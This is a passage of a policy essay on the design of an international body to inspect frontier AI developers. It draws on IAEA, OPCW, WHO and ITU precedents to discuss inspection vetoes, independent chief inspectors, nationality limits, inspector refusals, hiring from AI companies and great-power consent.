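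National practice shows why the duty should be in the treaty. The British institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies, The New York Times reports. The Standing reports in *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) that American officials last June told the US testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its assessments. That report may be wrong or incomplete, because CAISI's parent agency, NIST, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released on 16 June.

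The head should also be able to order inspections, and the main question is who can stop one. Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection, made at short notice at a suspected site, needs the agreement of the whole council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. On a 20-seat board that included both the accuser and the accused, 15 of the other 18 members would have to vote to stop the inspection, so it would go ahead if four of them declined.

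One weakness of this rule is that a government has to make the accusation. In 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines why Washington, if it knew enough to choose targets, had not asked for an inspection. If the head of the organization could order inspections, subject to the same three-quarters override, no government would have to make an accusation. This combination is untested. The closest precedent is Blix's 1993 demand for an inspection in North Korea, which the Board supported and North Korea refused.

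Even twelve hours' warning of an inspection may be too long for AI. Radioactive waste is hard to hide quickly, but a company can delete records of a training run in minutes. Inspections would be of little use unless developers had to keep these records automatically, in a form they could not alter.

The WHO's experience is the best guide to the power to raise an alarm, and it suggests that the head's judgment affects how soon an alarm comes but does not reliably affect how the outbreak ends. An AI body should copy the Director-General's freedom to act before consulting a committee, and add the intermediate warning level that governments refused to give the WHO. The draft treaty would go further by letting its Director-General lower the permitted scale of training at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, which would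 limit the harm from a mistaken alarm and should make a cautious head more willing to raise one.

### Who signs the findings

The IAEA's Director General signs the inspection reports and appoints the chief inspector, who is one of the agency's deputy directors general. Olli Heinonen, who left that post in 2010, had a reputation for toughness on Iran, and Western governments worried that his successor would be less diligent, according to the Associated Press (2010). Director General Yukiya Amano could have chosen someone milder, but he appointed Heinonen's own deputy, Herman Nackaerts (World Nuclear News, *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*).

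An AI body should let its chief inspector sign technical findings and send them directly to the board and the public. The head could attach comments but not edit or delay the findings. If the IAEA had had this rule, ElBaradei could not have kept his staff's assessment of Iran to himself. Grossi's campaign for UN secretary-general would also raise fewer doubts about the agency's reports if someone who was not a candidate signed them.

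The evidence for separating technical rulings from the elected head is fairly good. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board ruled against the United States while an American was Secretary-General, and she had no part in the decision. But the Board has twelve part-time members, so the case doesn't show how a single chief inspector would behave.

A separate inspector could also damage the head's negotiations over access by publishing at a bad moment. That risk is worth accepting, because a head who controls the findings can offer to soften them in return for access. Governments would compete for the inspector's post too, and Africa's losses at the ITU in 2026 show that electing several officials does not guarantee a spread of regions. The board could choose the inspector by a two-thirds vote, without requiring a separate majority of hosts, for a single term that ends in a different year from the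 head's.

### Nationality limits

The evidence supports nationality limits on staff more than on the head. The number of a country's nationals on the professional staff grows faster when one of them holds a top post, whereas the head's nationality explained little about Taiwan's exclusion from the WHO and ICAO. A ban on heads from host states would also exclude many of the people who understand the technology best. It would be enough to require the head, the deputies and the chief inspector to come from different countries, as the ITU does for its five elected officials, and to allow no more than one of them from any host state and its closest allies combined.

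That rule would still need a ban on reserving posts for particular nationalities, such as the deputy's post that the IAEA customarily gives to a Russian. A cap on each nationality's share of the professional staff would limit the slower gains in staff share that a country makes after one of its nationals gets a top post.

Inspectors are harder to recruit. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* bars nationals of the accusing and inspected states from the inspection team. If China asked for an inspection of an American developer, this rule would exclude Americans and Chinese. Scher and colleagues estimated the size of the frontier AI workforce by adding up the people credited on six leading models, all from American or Chinese companies, and got 2,708. Many of those people hold passports from other countries, but the rule would still shrink a small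 pool of candidates.

Scher and colleagues instead propose that American and Chinese inspectors both approve any training run above a set size, in writing and on site. This is better for trust between the two governments but worse for company secrets, because each inspector could learn from a rival's methods. The chemical weapons rules protect secrets by letting the inspected state cover equipment and log off computer systems. Inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computers themselves, so an AI treaty would need other protections, such as letting inspectors run agreed checks without copying the model or the data.

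As a workable compromise, American and Chinese experts could design the checks together, and inspectors from third countries could carry them out. Training enough inspectors would take years.

### Who may refuse an inspector

IAEA rules let a state object to any inspector, and Iran's use of this right shows how this can weaken inspections. In 2010, the Associated Press reported, Amano said that the problem was "not the number of inspectors, but the quality and experience". After Iran's refusals in 2023, Grossi called the loss a "very serious blow", but the Board took no action that November, according to Davenport's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (2023). *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, suggests that Iran chose the inspectors by nationality, after France and Germany had sponsored a move against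 it. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the decision (IAEA, 2024).

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* are stricter in two ways. An objection to an approved inspector takes thirty days to take effect, and a state that has received notice of an inspection cannot remove anyone from the team. These rules prevent last-minute obstruction, but a state can still gradually exclude the best inspectors by refusing them in advance, without giving a reason.

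An AI body would start with far fewer experts than the IAEA, and losing a third of them could end its work in a country. It should let each state refuse only a few inspectors a year, require a reason for each refusal, and give its board a month to overturn it. Companies should have a narrower right to refuse. A developer has fair grounds to object to an inspector who left a competitor last year, and an ethics officer could settle the matter in days, but the developer should not be able to refuse an inspector for being too strict.

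### Recruiting from the companies

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a public body can hire people with the right skills. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and leaders who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The New York Times reports that staff other than senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many turned down offers worth millions to serve what some call a "tour of duty".

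The institute has the support of a single government that wanted it to succeed and is in a city where AI researchers already live, advantages that an international body would lack. It has had about £360 million in public money, while the American centre expected about $10 million this year. According to NIST's page on the centre, updated on 30 September, the team assessing frontier models was not hiring (NIST (2026)). Britain's success therefore shows what money and political support can achieve, but it does not predict how a body run by twenty governments would perform.

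Higher pay would help and would be cheap by the industry's standards. Paying fifty inspectors £1 million each would cost £50 million a year, nearly seven times the American centre's budget. But governments that cap their own officials' pay may refuse to fund such salaries for other countries' nationals.

Recruits from the companies bring conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale may have cost him a large gain. A rule requiring inspectors to sell shares in developers is essential, but it would deter people whose wealth is mostly in shares. The body could reduce the cost by letting them move the money into a broad fund before they start.

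The United States shows what happens without a settled rule on hiring from AI companies. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became head of CAISI in April 2026 and lost the job after four days (Straight Arrow News, *Third AI leader out in a year*). MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had realised where he used to work. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Nobody accused Burns of breaking a conflict-of-interest rule. A written rule that applied to every company would have either let him take the job on known conditions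 or ruled him out before he started.

It is harder to decide how long restrictions on movement between the body and industry should last. Barring inspectors from examining a former employer for two years does little harm, because they can examine other developers. Barring them from joining any developer for two years after they leave would discourage people who plan to return to industry after a short period of public service. A ban limited to the companies an inspector had examined in the year before leaving would be a reasonable compromise. There is little evidence on whether former employees are lenient toward their old companies. The British institute, which has leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This is mildly reassuring, though finding gaps also helps the institute justify its budget.

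Inspectors would need security clearance for tests that involve biological weapons or secret intelligence. Governments grant clearances and rarely explain a refusal, so a host state could keep out an inspector by denying clearance, without formally objecting. An international body would need to do its own vetting, with a deadline, and accept that some governments will not share their most sensitive material. The British institute recruits from the intelligence agencies, which helps it at home, but China would probably reject such people as inspectors.

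### Great powers and consent

Many sceptics expect the great powers to control any body that oversees frontier AI, whatever its rules. This is plausible because, as Arias and colleagues explain, international organizations need money and legitimacy from powerful states and defer to those states rather than risk their withdrawal. The United States organized Bustani's dismissal, and it left the WHO when it disliked the results. Russia and the United States ignored the Radio Regulations Board.

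Rules have still affected what the great powers could do. The United States could end Boutros-Ghali's tenure at the UN but not ElBaradei's at the IAEA. Great powers have had more control over what happens after a finding than over the finding itself. The sceptics' argument is stronger for AI, since ElBaradei was safe partly because so many governments agreed with him about a country other than their own. None of the four bodies has made a great power admit inspectors it did not want.

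Another objection is that the great powers would never consent to a body independent enough to be useful. The American government already rejects international control of AI and would be unlikely to welcome a foreign chief inspector who could publish findings about American companies without its permission.

The best option is to give the countries that host frontier AI developers influence where it does least harm. They could have a blocking share of the vote on the choice of head and on the budget, but no vote on whether a finding is published or whether an inspection of their own territory goes ahead. The United States, Russia and China all joined the chemical weapons treaty, under which none of them can stop an inspection alone. However, that treaty protects secrets generously and covers chemicals rather than an industry they regard as decisive, so it is only moderate evidence that they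 would accept the same terms for AI.

Governments could also consent in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes five phases. National institutes would first test models, then share data and run joint tests. Governments would next agree on common safeguards at summits. Inspectors would then start comparing companies' public statements with independent findings, and trial audits of data centres would come last. A gradual start would train inspectors, but governments could stop after the second phase, which is roughly where they are now.

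If either the United States or China refuses to join at all, no voting rule will help. Without that country, the body could still test publicly available models and publish the results, but it could not see how the country's companies had trained them or what they had withheld.
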